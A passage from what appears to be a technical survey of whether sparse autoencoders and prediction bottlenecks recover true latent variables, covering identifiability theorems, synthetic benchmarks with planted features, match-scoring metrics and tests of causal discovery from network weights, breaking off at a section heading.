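This calculation compares only two sets of axes. A theorem has to rule out every alternative, including dictionaries with more units than the activations have dimensions. The result by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg described earlier does this for activations that are exact sparse sums. Even if only one right answer exists, training may miss it. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. They model activations as sparse sums with non-negative strengths and note that such a decomposition isn't unique without further conditions. They prove that a particular training algorithm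 recovers all the true directions if the data follow their model. The algorithm adjusts each unit's offset during training so that the unit activates rarely but doesn't stop activating entirely.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves recovery for ordinary SAE training, but only in an extreme case. As the variables become so rare that almost every input has at most one active, the true directions become the unique best solution for a wide enough SAE. The shrinking and vanishing that prevent recovery in other cases do not happen when a variable is active alone. This case is far from that of a language model, where researchers commonly allow an SAE dozens of active units per input.

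### Instruments that respond to one variable

Variables that are always active can still be identifiable if each observed quantity depends on only a few of them. Suppose a weather station has two barometers and two hygrometers. If the variables are pressure and humidity, each instrument depends on one variable, for four dependencies in total. If the variables are instead the sum and difference of pressure and humidity, each instrument depends on both, for a total of eight. Choosing the pair with fewer dependencies gives pressure and humidity, even if both are Gaussian and the likelihood alone cannot distinguish the two pairs.

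Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, turned this idea into a theorem and a method, the sparse variational autoencoder. In their model, the j-th observed quantity is

xⱼ = fⱼ(wⱼ ⊙ z) + noise,

where the vector wⱼ multiplies each variable in z by its own weight, and most of the weights are zero. The weights are the same for all inputs. The variables z are Gaussian and may be correlated.

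The theorem needs anchor features, which are columns of the data (not units of a sparse code) that each depend on only one variable. Each variable must have at least two anchors that depend on it through the same function, but nobody has to know in advance which columns they are. If pressure and humidity have variance 1 and correlation 0.6, the two barometers have a covariance of 1 with each other but only 0.6 with a hygrometer. The covariances therefore show which instruments measure the same variable, and each group gives a noisy reading of that variable.

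This works only if each variable varies more than it covaries with any other. In an example from Moran and colleagues, if every news article about sports also discussed politics and vice versa, a sports word would be as strongly correlated with a politics word as with another sports word, and the two topics could not be told apart from the data. A last assumption ensures that an anchor covaries more with its partner than with any column that mixes several variables.

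Under these assumptions, the data determine the variables up to their order and a separate invertible function for each, which is enough to interpret units individually. In a test with seven observed columns and two variables correlated at 0.6, the method started with five units, removed three and recovered both variables. An ordinary variational autoencoder recovered one fairly well and missed the other. When the correlation was varied, the sparse version's recovery stayed steady up to about 0.4 and then declined.

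Each column must mean the same thing for every input, which is true of genes and words but not pixels. It is also true of neurons, since neuron 12 is the same neuron on every input, but superposition makes it doubtful that any neurons are anchors.

### When two sparse autoencoders must agree

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines identifiability without reference to a language model's true variables, since these are unknown. Under this definition, an SAE is nearly identifiable if any two training runs with unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and codes, up to the order and sign of the units.

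Agreement on the dictionary is not enough. Consider a plane with four unit directions, two along the axes and two in between:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (1, 0.5)/1.118, d₄ = (0.5, 1)/1.118.

In a dictionary containing the vectors d₁, d₂, d₃ and d₄, the activation (1, 1) can equal both d₁ + d₂ and 0.745 d₃ + 0.745 d₄. Both codes have two active units and zero error, but they share no units. Nelson and colleagues use a dictionary of this kind to prove that two SAEs can have identical dictionaries and the same reconstruction error but differ in which units are active.

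They then give four conditions under which two SAEs must nearly agree:

- The reconstruction error is low on practically all inputs.
- Directions that the SAE uses together are close to perpendicular.
- Units fire in varied combinations, so that no two always fire together.
- Within each combination, the strengths vary freely enough to fill a volume.

The second condition has a precise form. For a dictionary D and a code z,

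(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²,

where δ is small and z may use any units that are active on either of two observed inputs. The classical version of this condition, called the restricted isometry property, applies to all possible combinations of units, and there are far too many of those to check.

Suppose two codes z and z′ both rebuild the same activation exactly. Their difference uses only units that are active in at least one of them, and D maps it to zero. If δ is below 1, the inequality implies that D cannot map a nonzero difference of this kind to zero, so the two codes are the same. The four directions in the plane violate this condition because d₁ + d₂ − 0.745 d₃ − 0.745 d₄ is zero.

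The other two conditions determine the dictionary itself and exclude the cases in which the sparsity calculation above failed. Nelson and colleagues had to strengthen the last condition after checking their proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. Their original version required only one well-spread batch of codes for each combination of units, but the proof requires the codes to remain well spread even among only those inputs that also share a combination in the second SAE.

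Two SAEs that agree can both be wrong. In the earlier example of animals and dogs, if the overall strength of each activation varies and only one unit may be active per input, the only dictionary with zero error has one unit for animals other than dogs and one for dogs. Every successful training run therefore finds it. The result is perfectly identifiable in this sense, although the "animal" unit does not activate on dogs because of absorption. Nelson and colleagues call agreement between runs a prerequisite for finding the true variables, but do not claim that their conditions guarantee finding them.

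### What labels and sparsity achieve together

A forecasting network has labels as well as inputs, and labels carry information that the impossibility theorem assumes away. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, study classifiers. Hidden variables z produce the input through an unknown invertible function, and the probabilities of the labels are

p(y | z) = softmax(W*z),

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. Let n′ be the rank of W*, which is the number of independent combinations of the variables that affect the labels, and let m be the number of units in the layer.

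If m is at least n′, the activations of every network with the lowest possible loss are a linear map of the true variables, Az, plus a part that doesn't affect the output. This holds even though the network could have computed far more complicated functions. If m is smaller than n′, the best solution is generally nonlinear, so a bottleneck that is too narrow distorts the information it keeps as well as losing some. Zhou and Klindt tested this threshold with n′ = 8. With fewer than eight units, a nonlinear encoder had a lower loss than a linear one for all three distributions of the variables, and with eight or more, both reached almost zero loss.

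Going from a linear map to single variables takes more assumptions, and Zhou and Klindt prove two separate results. The first applies when the layer has exactly as many units as there are variables. It assumes that the variables and activations are non-negative, that the variables are exponentially distributed within each class, that the variance of each unit is fixed, and that training favours small activations. Under these assumptions, each unit represents exactly one variable, up to scale.

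For example, let z₁ and z₂ be independent exponential variables with mean 1 and variance 1. A unit that holds z₁ has an average squared activation of 1 + 1² = 2. A unit that holds (z₁ + z₂)/√2 has the same variance but a mean of √2, so its average squared activation is 1 + 2 = 3, and it uses more energy. The other mixture, (z₁ − z₂)/√2, would use less energy, but it is sometimes negative, so a nonnegative unit cannot hold it.

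The second result is closer to the situation of SAEs, where there are more variables than units. It assumes that at most k variables are active at once and that the labels depend on the variables z only through a compressed version A*z. The key requirement is the spark condition, which says that A* does not map any nonzero vector with 2k or fewer nonzero entries to zero. Two different codes with at most k active variables differ by such a vector, so they have different compressed versions, and A*z determines z.

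The pentagon from the first section meets this condition for one active variable at a time but not for two, because any two of its five directions are independent but any three directions in a plane are dependent. This is why two non-neighbouring variables could together produce the same activation as the one between them. More generally, the condition can hold in m dimensions only if k is at most m/2.

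The spark condition guarantees a unique answer when A is known, but an SAE also has to learn the directions, which is harder. In a simulation by Zhou and Klindt, sparse decoding with access to the true variables during fitting recovered them almost perfectly at every sparsity level they tried. Sparse dictionary learning without that access reached an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables when one variable was active per input, and a clearly lower correlation when more were active.

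### Which assumptions one can check

A trained SAE's reconstruction error is easy to measure. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, after scaling each activation to length 1. The mean squared error ranged from 0.148 to 0.179, depending on the design. On one kind of synthetic data, their best design reached 0.001. Their theorem guarantees exact agreement between runs only as the error approaches zero, so it doesn't firmly guarantee agreement for the language model. On that model, the design with the lowest error had the least agreement between runs.

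One can also measure how close to perpendicular the directions are. If G is the table of overlaps among a set S of unit directions, the measure is

R(S) = tr(G²)/|S| − 1.

For two directions, R equals the squared cosine of the angle between them, so 0 means perpendicular. A standard top-k SAE on Pythia scored 0.183. Penalizing R during training lowered the score to 0.114, close to the roughly 0.10 that SAEs scored on synthetic data with random directions. That is encouraging, but R is an average, and the theorem depends on the worst combination.

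One can also check whether the units an SAE learned fire in varied combinations. But this check cannot detect two true variables that always occur together, because the SAE may have represented both with a single unit, which would look normal.

The remaining assumptions are about the unknown variables. Without knowing these variables or how the data depend on them, researchers cannot test whether a column is an anchor, whether at most k true variables are active, or whether A* satisfies the spark condition. Zhou and Klindt say their idealised assumptions rarely hold exactly in real data. In their simulations, moderate departures from several of these assumptions did little harm, but allowing variables to be negative badly damaged the match between single units and single variables. They think the largest gap is whether real data have a true sparse generating process at all, which they suspect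 may be a philosophical question.

### Adding information from outside

If the data don't determine the variables, a researcher can add information. In an early example, *Gated Variational Autoencoders* (Vowels, Camgoz and Bowden, 2019) uses paired images to separate variables. The method divides the code into blocks. For the size block, it trains the network to take one image and produce a different image in which the shape has the same size. Size is the only variable the two images reliably share, so only size helps that block reduce the error.

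In this method, all blocks pass information forward, but the gates let the training signal flow back through just one of them, depending on what the two images have in common. This is weak supervision because the network learns only from which images are paired and is never given the size itself. However, the researchers needed full labels to form the pairs for the synthetic shapes. The method is meant to separate variables in different blocks, not those within a block, so the pairing doesn't distinguish horizontal from vertical position when they share a block.

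Another source of information is a known causal graph. Bing, Wahl and Runge (2026), in *Structural Causal Bottleneck Models*, study systems in which one large set of measurements affects another only through a short summary. Rainfall over West Africa, for instance, may depend on the temperatures of the Pacific only through whether the ocean is in its El Niño or La Niña phase. For a single cause X and effect Y, the model is

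Y = f(b(X)) + noise,

where b computes the summary, or bottleneck. One can relabel the summary with any invertible function ψ and let f undo the relabelling, and nothing observable changes. Bing and colleagues prove that this is the only freedom left if the graph is known, the noise is additive and f never gives the same result for two different summaries.

Recovery is therefore only up to a bijection, the weakest grade in the table. If the summary has several units, none of them has to correspond to a variable, but a single continuous unit is the true summary on an unknown scale.

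Even the weakest grade is enough to answer some causal questions. If two values of X have the same summary, setting X to either one has the same effect on Y, and relabelling the summaries doesn't change which values share one. Bing and colleagues demonstrate this with an example in which X is a point in the plane and has two effects. One effect depends only on the point's distance from the centre, and the other only on its quadrant. The learned bottlenecks divided the plane into rings for the first effect and quadrants for the second.

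They also tested bottlenecks of the wrong size. The true summary had 10 dimensions, and the researchers tried every size from 1 up to that of X, which was 50 in the linear case and 100 in the nonlinear one. Recovery improved until the size reached 10 and then stayed level, so only a bottleneck that was too small lost information. This doesn't show that the extra units can be interpreted, because the score counts information about the true summary wherever it appears in the learned one and doesn't test whether single units match single variables.

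*Discovering Hidden Predictive States in Kinetic Transport* (Zhu, 2026) is an example from physics of how to report results at these weaker grades. Zhu looks for the few quantities one must keep from a detailed model of moving heat carriers to predict how the heat will spread. Zhu proposes a network with a gate on each hidden coordinate and a penalty on the number of open gates, but tests only simpler linear models. Zhu does not interpret single gates as unique physical modes, because an invertible change of coordinates would give different gates but the same predictions.

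Zhu compares whole subspaces and the responses they produce. In a model with three velocities, changing the hidden coordinates strongly altered how much each one overlapped with known physical quantities, but not the physical direction they jointly encoded. In a larger model with 32 channels, deleting one such direction raised the relative prediction error from 0.0005 to 0.082, and refitting the dynamics of the remaining coordinates lowered it only to 0.054. The direction was necessary for that set of retained coordinates, but it combined several branches of carriers and matched no single textbook quantity.

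## Testing recovery on data with planted variables

Many of the assumptions that would guarantee recovery are about variables nobody can observe in a real network. Researchers therefore also test recovery on artificial activations, which they generate from variables they choose. They train a bottleneck on the activations alone, then compare the learned units with the planted variables.

### Building the data

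*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso) describes a general version of the procedure. It starts with N random unit vectors dᵢ in D dimensions, one for each variable. If N is larger than D, the vectors must overlap, as they do in superposition. Each variable gets a firing rate pᵢ, the share of inputs on which it is active. The rates can be equal or long-tailed, with a few common variables and many rare ones. Long-tailed rates are closer to how often words and concepts occur in text.

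To correlate the variables, the generator draws correlated numbers for each input, one per variable, from a standard normal distribution. A variable fires if its number exceeds a threshold. For a firing rate of 5%, the threshold is 1.64, because 5% of draws exceed that value. Two variables with positively correlated numbers fire together more often than independent ones would, but each keeps its own rate.

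Adding a hierarchy requires one more rule, such as setting "dog" to zero whenever "animal" is inactive. This rule also makes dogs rarer. If "animal" fires on 10% of inputs and the generator draws "dog" independently at 5%, only 0.5% of inputs include a dog. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso correct for this by drawing the child variable more often, at 50% in this example. Without such a correction, researchers cannot tell whether an SAE failed because of the hierarchy or the rarity.

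Finally, each active variable gets a strength cᵢ, and the activation is the sum

a = b + Σᵢ cᵢ dᵢ,

where b is a constant offset. The SAE trains on millions of such activations. Then the researchers match its units to the variables, and the share of variables that counts as recovered depends partly on the matching rule, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out.

### Scoring a match

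The simplest score is the best cosine. For each planted direction dᵢ, it takes the unit whose decoder direction wⱼ is closest:

best cosine of i = maxⱼ (dᵢ · wⱼ) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖).

A best cosine of 1 means that some unit points exactly along the variable. Researchers average this score over the variables or count how many exceed a threshold such as 0.8. The score can mislead when two variables share a best unit. If a unit points halfway between two perpendicular variables, both have a best cosine of 0.71, although no unit represents either of them. Chance alone also gives a score well above zero. In 100 dimensions, a dictionary of 3,200 random directions would have a best cosine of about 0.35 with a typical variable.

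One-to-one matching stops a unit from counting twice. An algorithm pairs units with variables so that the total cosine is as large as possible, and the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average over the pairs:

MCC = (1 / min(L, N)) Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|,

where L is the number of units and all directions have length 1. Suppose that a second unit in the example above points along neither variable. The average best cosine is still 0.71, but the MCC is only 0.35. However, if there are fewer units than variables, the average covers only the matched pairs, so a variable without a unit doesn't lower the score. Confusingly, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, use the same abbreviation for the correlation between a unit's strength and its variable's strength across inputs, which is a different test.

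Cosines compare decoder directions, while the encoder determines when a unit fires. This is how Bal could find units that matched a variable almost perfectly but never fired when it was present. Firing needs its own scores, which treat each unit as a detector for its matched variable. Precision is the share of the unit's firings on which the variable is present. Recall is the share of the variable's occurrences on which the unit fires. F1 combines them:

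F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 does not depend on how strongly the unit fires. An average F1 can also hide a failure on rare variables. If F1 is 0.95 for the most frequent three quarters of the variables and 0.15 for the rest, the average is still 0.75. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a separate F1 for the least frequent quarter, which would reveal such a failure.

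The last score is explained variance:

1 − E‖a − â‖² / E‖a − E[a]‖²,

where â is the reconstruction. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always predicting the average activation. The formula doesn't contain the planted variables, so researchers can also use it on real networks, but for the same reason it can't show whether the units match anything.

The SAE in the earlier animal example, which shows absorption, scores well on all of these measures. One of its units points along "animal" but fires only for the 50 animals that are not dogs. The other fires for all 20 dogs but points halfway between "animal" and "dog."

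| Score | "Animal" | "Dog" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best cosine | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| F1 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The explained variance is 1. The "animal" unit has a perfect cosine but fires on the wrong inputs, and the "dog" unit has a perfect F1 but points in the wrong direction, so a claim of recovery needs both kinds of score.

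The two kinds of score can move in opposite directions. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made their planted variables vary more in strength, every SAE's MCC rose and its F1 fell. They suggest that strong firings make a direction easier to learn, while weak firings are hard to distinguish from overlap with other variables. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also describes a 2026 comparison by Chanin in which the two peaked at different numbers of active units.

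### A first success

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published an encouraging early result in 2022, in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report for the AI safety company Conjecture. They planted 512 variables in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, unequal firing rates and some correlation between variables. A plain SAE trained with an L1 penalty recovered almost all the planted directions, judged by the average best cosine similarity, though they had thought it might well reconstruct the activations with the wrong directions. Several other researchers later replicated the result.

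Recovery was good only when the penalty was within a certain range, which spanned almost a factor of ten. When the penalty was too low, the reconstruction error was small but recovery was poor. The number of units mattered less, since dictionaries of up to eight times the true size still recovered nearly everything. Larger dictionaries needed larger penalties, though. Sharkey later regretted dividing the penalty by the number of units, because this made good settings harder to find.

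The team also trained SAEs on a small language model, where the true variables are unknown. They hoped to find the right settings using measures that had worked on the toy data, such as how closely dictionaries of different sizes matched. But the language model's plots looked too different from the toy data's, and its dictionaries matched much less closely. Sharkey now strongly suspects that those SAEs were undertrained. The report also listed ways the toy data might have been too easy, such as having only twice as many variables as dimensions.

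### Perfect settings, missing variables

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 independent variables in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per input. The ratio of 32 variables per dimension is in the range of SAEs for language models. The SAEs had 3,200 units and a target of 20 active units, so both settings matched the data.

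The study compared four designs: top-k, its batch version (BatchTopK), Matryoshka and JumpReLU. JumpReLU lets a unit's strength through only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that unit.

When all 3,200 variables had the same firing rate, top-k recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK had a unit with a cosine above 0.8 for only 3 variables, and the other two designs also recovered almost none. These three designs still explained about 67% of the variance.

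BatchTopK's failure here is odd because the number of active variables varied from input to input, mostly between about 15 and 25, and BatchTopK can adapt to this while top-k cannot. Korznikov and colleagues attribute top-k's success to its strict limit on active features, which leaves fewer alternative representations for training to find. If they are right, BatchTopK's looser limit still allowed the true variables, but training settled on a different representation.

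In a second version, the variables' firing rates were long-tailed, ranging from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 300,000. Each of the four designs explained 71% of the variance, but top-k recovered only 43% of the variables and the other three recovered 7 to 9%. Almost all the recovered variables were among the most frequent.

Some variables fire much more often than others, which helps explain how an SAE can reconstruct activations so well while recovering the variables so poorly. The most frequent 7% of the variables account for half of all firings, and the most frequent 43% account for almost 99%. An SAE can therefore rebuild much of a typical activation from common variables. Recovering 43% of the variables is a better result than it sounds for describing typical inputs, but a bad one for finding a rare variable.

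### How much depends on the generator

Top-k does not always do this well. Choi and colleagues planted between 3,072 and 12,288 variables in 768 dimensions, with an average of 60 active, and used four sets of firing rates from equal to strongly long-tailed. The table gives the average cosine after one-to-one matching for equal rates:

| Planted variables | Top-k | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| About 3,000 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
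| About 6,000 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| About 9,000 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| About 12,000 | 0.18 | 0.37 |

A random dictionary of the largest size would score about 0.14, so top-k had learned almost nothing about the planted directions there, although it still explained 40% of the variance. Long-tailed rates also made recovery worse.

Choi and colleagues suspected the encoder was at fault, since it has to compute the whole code in a single step. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each activation, it searches for the non-negative code with the lowest sum of reconstruction error and L1 penalty. It then recomputes the strengths of the chosen units without the penalty, to remove the shrinkage the penalty causes, and updates the dictionary. An extra term penalizes similar directions among units that fire together. ConSDL recovered nearly all directions and strengths in all 16 combinations of size and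 firing rates.

This result shows that the data contained enough information to find the variables, even though the ordinary SAEs didn't recover them. Top-k did find the directions when there were about 3,000 variables, but even then its strengths had a correlation of only 0.86 with the true ones. Searching for the best code with the same dictionary raised this to 0.95. But the planted variables fired independently, so ConSDL's success doesn't show that it would avoid absorption.

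In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) tested the plain L1 design on data with hierarchy. The data had 256 variables in 64 dimensions, and without hierarchy about eight were active at a time. Some variables formed pairs in which the second could fire only with the first. None of the 200 SAEs recovered all the variables at a threshold of 0.95, and only 0.42% of the possible individual matches succeeded, although reconstruction was nearly perfect. The median best cosine was between 0.47 and 0.73 depending on the settings, compared with about 0.34 for 256 random directions, so the SAEs had learned a little about the variables.

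Recovery failed just as badly without any pairs, so hierarchy was not the main cause. Absorption wasn't the cause either, because no SAE contained a merged unit under Plascencia's definition. In theory, the code with the lowest loss merges the two variables of a pair, at least when there are only two variables in total, but training ended in a code with 10 to 28 times the true density of active units.

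Such dense codes suggest that the penalty may have been too weak, the failure Sharkey and his coauthors had warned about. However, the best cosines peaked at a penalty of 0.003 and were lower at 0.01, the highest value tested, so a stronger penalty might not have helped. Doubling the training for the best setting also made little difference, raising the median best cosine from 0.727 to 0.729.

### A benchmark with hierarchy and correlation

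*SynthSAEBench* combines these difficulties in one standard dataset. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso planted 16,384 variables in 768 dimensions. The variables have long-tailed activation rates and weak correlations, and an average of 34 are active per input. Of these variables, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which a child can be active only when its parent is, and at most one child of each parent can be active at a time.

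The SAEs had only 4,096 units, so they could not recover every variable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they think SAEs for language models always have fewer units than there are true variables. A reasonable goal is for each unit to track one variable cleanly, but no design achieved this. Matryoshka SAEs had the best average F1, about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained on the true labels, one for each of the 4,096 most frequent variables, reached 0.974. The activations therefore contained enough information for a linear classifier to detect these variables.

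Allowing more active units raised recall but lowered precision, so no setting fixed both. Stronger correlations between variables raised the explained variance of most SAEs but slightly lowered F1, as expected if units mix correlated variables.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 but poor explained variance. Their training objective helps explain both results. It adds up four reconstruction errors, for the first 128 units, the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096. In the animal example, suppose that the smallest group has room for only one of the two units. If that unit is "animal," the squared error is 20, as before. If it is "animal except dogs," both parts of the 20 dog activations are missing, so the error is 40. Absorption therefore doubles the smallest group's error, whereas it adds no error in an ordinary SAE, where both units are always available. But the early units are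 trained to reduce several errors at once, so the full set reconstructs less well than it would if it were trained only on the full reconstruction error.

This would also explain why Matryoshka SAEs did poorly in the main experiment by Korznikov and colleagues. The variables in that experiment were independent, so there was no absorption to prevent and nothing to offset the Matryoshka SAEs' disadvantage.

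By contrast, matching pursuit SAEs had the best explained variance but poor MCC and F1. They select units one at a time, each time choosing the unit that best fits the part of the activation that earlier units left unexplained. Each choice can therefore compensate for earlier errors, whether or not the chosen unit's variable is present.

In the pentagon from the first section, when two non-neighbouring variables are both on at full strength, matching pursuit would select only the unit for the variable between them. The reconstruction would be perfect, but the code would miss both variables that are present and include one that is absent.

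Such coincidences are more common when directions overlap more. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap by reducing the number of dimensions, explained variance fell for the other designs but rose for matching pursuit, even as its MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that more flexible encoders may easily overfit this way. ConSDL is a counterexample, since it also optimises the code for each input. However, it had enough units for every variable and a penalty on total strength, and nobody has yet shown that it works when the dictionary is too small.

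The ranking of the designs is less settled than the benchmark paper suggests. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same dataset:

| Design | Explained variance, 20 active units | Average best cosine, 20 active units | Explained variance, 100 active units | Average best cosine, 100 active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
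| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Here Matryoshka SAEs match the variables worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't report results for plain top-k, so top-k's lead doesn't contradict their findings, but the order of the other three does. Part of the difference may come from training, because they added a special loss to revive inactive units in Matryoshka SAEs and found that it helped most when few units were active.

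The scores may also be calculated differently. A dictionary of 4,096 units could not come near an average best cosine of 0.825 over all 16,384 variables, because most variables would have no unit of their own. So either the average is over units instead of variables, or the dictionaries were larger than the benchmark recommends. It would be unwise to choose between the designs until someone trains and scores them all in the same way.

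### Images with known factors

Researchers can also use planted variables to generate images, which an ordinary network then turns into activations. Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) used two standard datasets of this kind in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*. dSprites contains white shapes that vary in five ways, and Shapes3D contains coloured three-dimensional scenes that vary in six. They trained a variational autoencoder with a code of ten numbers and attached an SAE with 8,192 units to one of its internal layers. During training, they reduced the number of active units per image from 500 to 50.

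A unit counted as dead if it was active on fewer than 0.1% of images. With 500 active units, 1.2% of the units were dead on dSprites and 4.8% on Shapes3D. With 50 active units, 34.4% were dead on dSprites and 62.7% on Shapes3D. With an L1 penalty, 41.7% were dead on dSprites and 90.6% on Shapes3D. Training for another 100 epochs revived none of the dead units on dSprites and few on Shapes3D.

Units can die without any variable being lost, so this isn't necessarily the collapse of interpretability that the paper calls it. Even with 62.7% of units dead, about 3,000 remained for six variables. The number of specialised units is more relevant. The paper counts a unit as specialised if its mutual information with a single variable is above 0.5, but its tables give inconsistent counts. For dSprites, one table gives 1,188 specialised units with 50 active units, while another gives 328 with 50 active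 units and 1,188 with 500.

The figure of 328 for dSprites is probably a mistake. It matches the Shapes3D figure down to the margin of error, and the results of the extended training on dSprites start from about 1,188. If it is a mistake, the paper does not report how many units were specialised at 500 on dSprites, and its claim of a decline on that dataset has no support. For Shapes3D, the reported drop from 905 to 328 is consistent across the tables.

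The paper's main claim is a paradox: the units collapsed while a standard measure of disentanglement, the mutual information gap, stayed stable. For each true variable, this measure takes the unit that carries the most information about it and the unit that carries the second most, and divides the difference by the variable's total information:

gap = (I₁ − I₂) / H.

The final score is the average over the variables and is high if each variable is concentrated in one unit. But Roy and colleagues describe it as a measurement of the autoencoder's latent space, which appears to mean the ten numbers of its code, not the 8,192 sparse units. A score for the ten numbers can stay the same even when the sparse units change. In some cases, the score was also too noisy to establish that it was stable. With the L1 penalty on dSprites, it averaged 0.226 over three training runs, with a standard deviation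 of 0.248.

### From planted variables to real networks

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. SAEs assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, which is true by construction in the benchmark. A design that fails there is therefore unlikely to work on a real network, where the assumption may not hold. SAEs do poorly on the benchmark even though its variables are directions, which answers the common defence that SAEs do poorly on language models because those models do not store variables as directions.

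The argument works only if the artificial data is easier than the real data in every way that matters, and nobody knows whether it is. The random directions in *SynthSAEBench* have an average largest overlap of about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would have that much overlap if it stored a billion variables. If the model stores far fewer, or places variables that often occur together at wider angles, overlap could make recovery harder in the benchmark than in the model. They acknowledge not knowing how to set the number of variables, the overlap, the correlations or the depth of the hierarchy, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include.

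Some evidence suggests that the benchmark resembles language models in relevant ways. Earlier work on language models had also found that Matryoshka SAEs give good matches but poor reconstruction, that matching pursuit does the reverse, and that there is a gap between SAE units and trained classifiers. This makes the benchmark a plausible place to look for the causes of these patterns, but it doesn't show that the recovery scores carry over to language models.

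Success on artificial data carries over to real activations even less reliably. Recovery depended so strongly on the number of variables and their firing rates that Choi and colleagues consider it unclear which of their settings best reflects real activations. Korznikov and colleagues found that top-k SAEs recovered 99.9% of the planted variables, but on activations from Gemma-2-2B, top-k SAEs with parts frozen at random values remained competitive with fully trained ones. They conclude that the success on planted variables was an artifact of the simplified data.

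## Testing whether a prediction bottleneck reveals causal links

The experiments with planted variables tested whether single units match variables. A separate claim is that the weights of a network trained only to predict show the causal links between variables. Suppose a station records pressure, humidity and wind every hour, and a network with a narrow middle layer learns to predict the next hour's readings. Its weights should then show which of these variables drive which. If this were true, every good forecasting network could also be used to discover causes.

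### Reading links from the weights

Let K be the number of recorded series and d the number of units in the narrow layer. A d × K table of weights, W_in, carries the series into the units, and a K × d table, W_out, carries the units to the K predictions. The readout is

S = |W_out W_in|.

Entry Sᵢⱼ is supposed to give the strength of the link from series j to series i. Large entries count as links, except on the diagonal, where each series predicts itself.

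Such links are usually judged by Granger causality. Series j Granger-causes series i if the past of j improves the prediction of i beyond what the other recorded pasts allow. Because this criterion concerns only prediction, a barometer that falls before a storm Granger-causes storms if nobody recorded the air pressure itself, even though the barometer doesn't produce them. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true link ranks above a randomly chosen absent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

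A narrow layer can distort S because it limits the number of units without limiting the number of links. Suppose B repeats the last value of A, and D repeats the last value of C, where A and C are independent noise with variance 1. The layer has one unit. If the unit carries A, it predicts B perfectly and D not at all, for a total squared error of 1. If it carries A + C and predicts half of that sum for both B and D, the total error is also 1, but S then contains four equally strong links, two of which don't exist. If A and C are positively correlated, this second solution has the lower error.

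### Simpler methods did better

In *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026) trained Mamba, a state-space model that carries a running summary of the past from step to step. S initially appeared to recover the links in simulated data, which seemed to support the claim. They then tested the claim with five controls.

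One control replaced Mamba with a linear bottleneck. Across six simulated datasets and ten seeds, the linear version did as well or better every time. On ten randomly linked series, it scored 0.99 and Mamba scored 0.93. On the Lorenz system, which has three variables and chaotic dynamics, it scored 0.94 and Mamba scored 0.52, which is close to guessing. In a linear bottleneck, the product W_out W_in is a table of regression coefficients, so the apparent causal discovery was ordinary regression on the previous time step.

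Lade and colleagues next compared the bottleneck with tuned versions of standard regressions. The strongest was Lasso, which predicts each series from the others with an L1 penalty on the coefficients. The bottleneck recovered links better than the best of these regressions in only 6 of 48 settings, and its predictions were never better. On another set of simulated processes with 20 series, Lasso scored 0.98 and the bottleneck scored 0.73.

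The bottleneck model forecast poorly, so it is a poor test of what good forecasters reveal. Lasso is a better test because it had the lowest prediction error of the regressions in all 48 settings, and it recovered the links best in 38. Training for prediction did expose links here, but the method that did it best limited the number of links instead of passing everything through a few units.

The third control used Lorenz-96, a simulated system with known equations, and two sets of real records. On Lorenz-96, the Mamba bottleneck scored 0.722. PCMCI, a causal-discovery method that tests whether two series remain related once others are taken into account, scored 0.986. Classical Granger tests scored 0.979 and Lasso 0.974. (The paper lists 90 true links for these ten variables, which must be a slip, because that is every possible link and the AUROC needs some absent ones.)

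On monthly climate indices, the bottleneck scored 0.820 over five seeds, ahead of PCMCI at 0.704. But there are only three true links and 27 absent ones, so each score rests on 81 comparisons between a true link and an absent one. The ranking also depends heavily on which links are listed as true. An earlier list included links between ENSO and SOI, two indices that measure the same physical signal with opposite signs. Correcting the list moved the bottleneck from fourth of six methods to first, and Granger tests from first to last. Lade and colleagues attribute the reversal to removing two links, although their count of true links falls from six to three. They don't treat the corrected ranking as evidence of causal discovery.

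### The advantage from interventions

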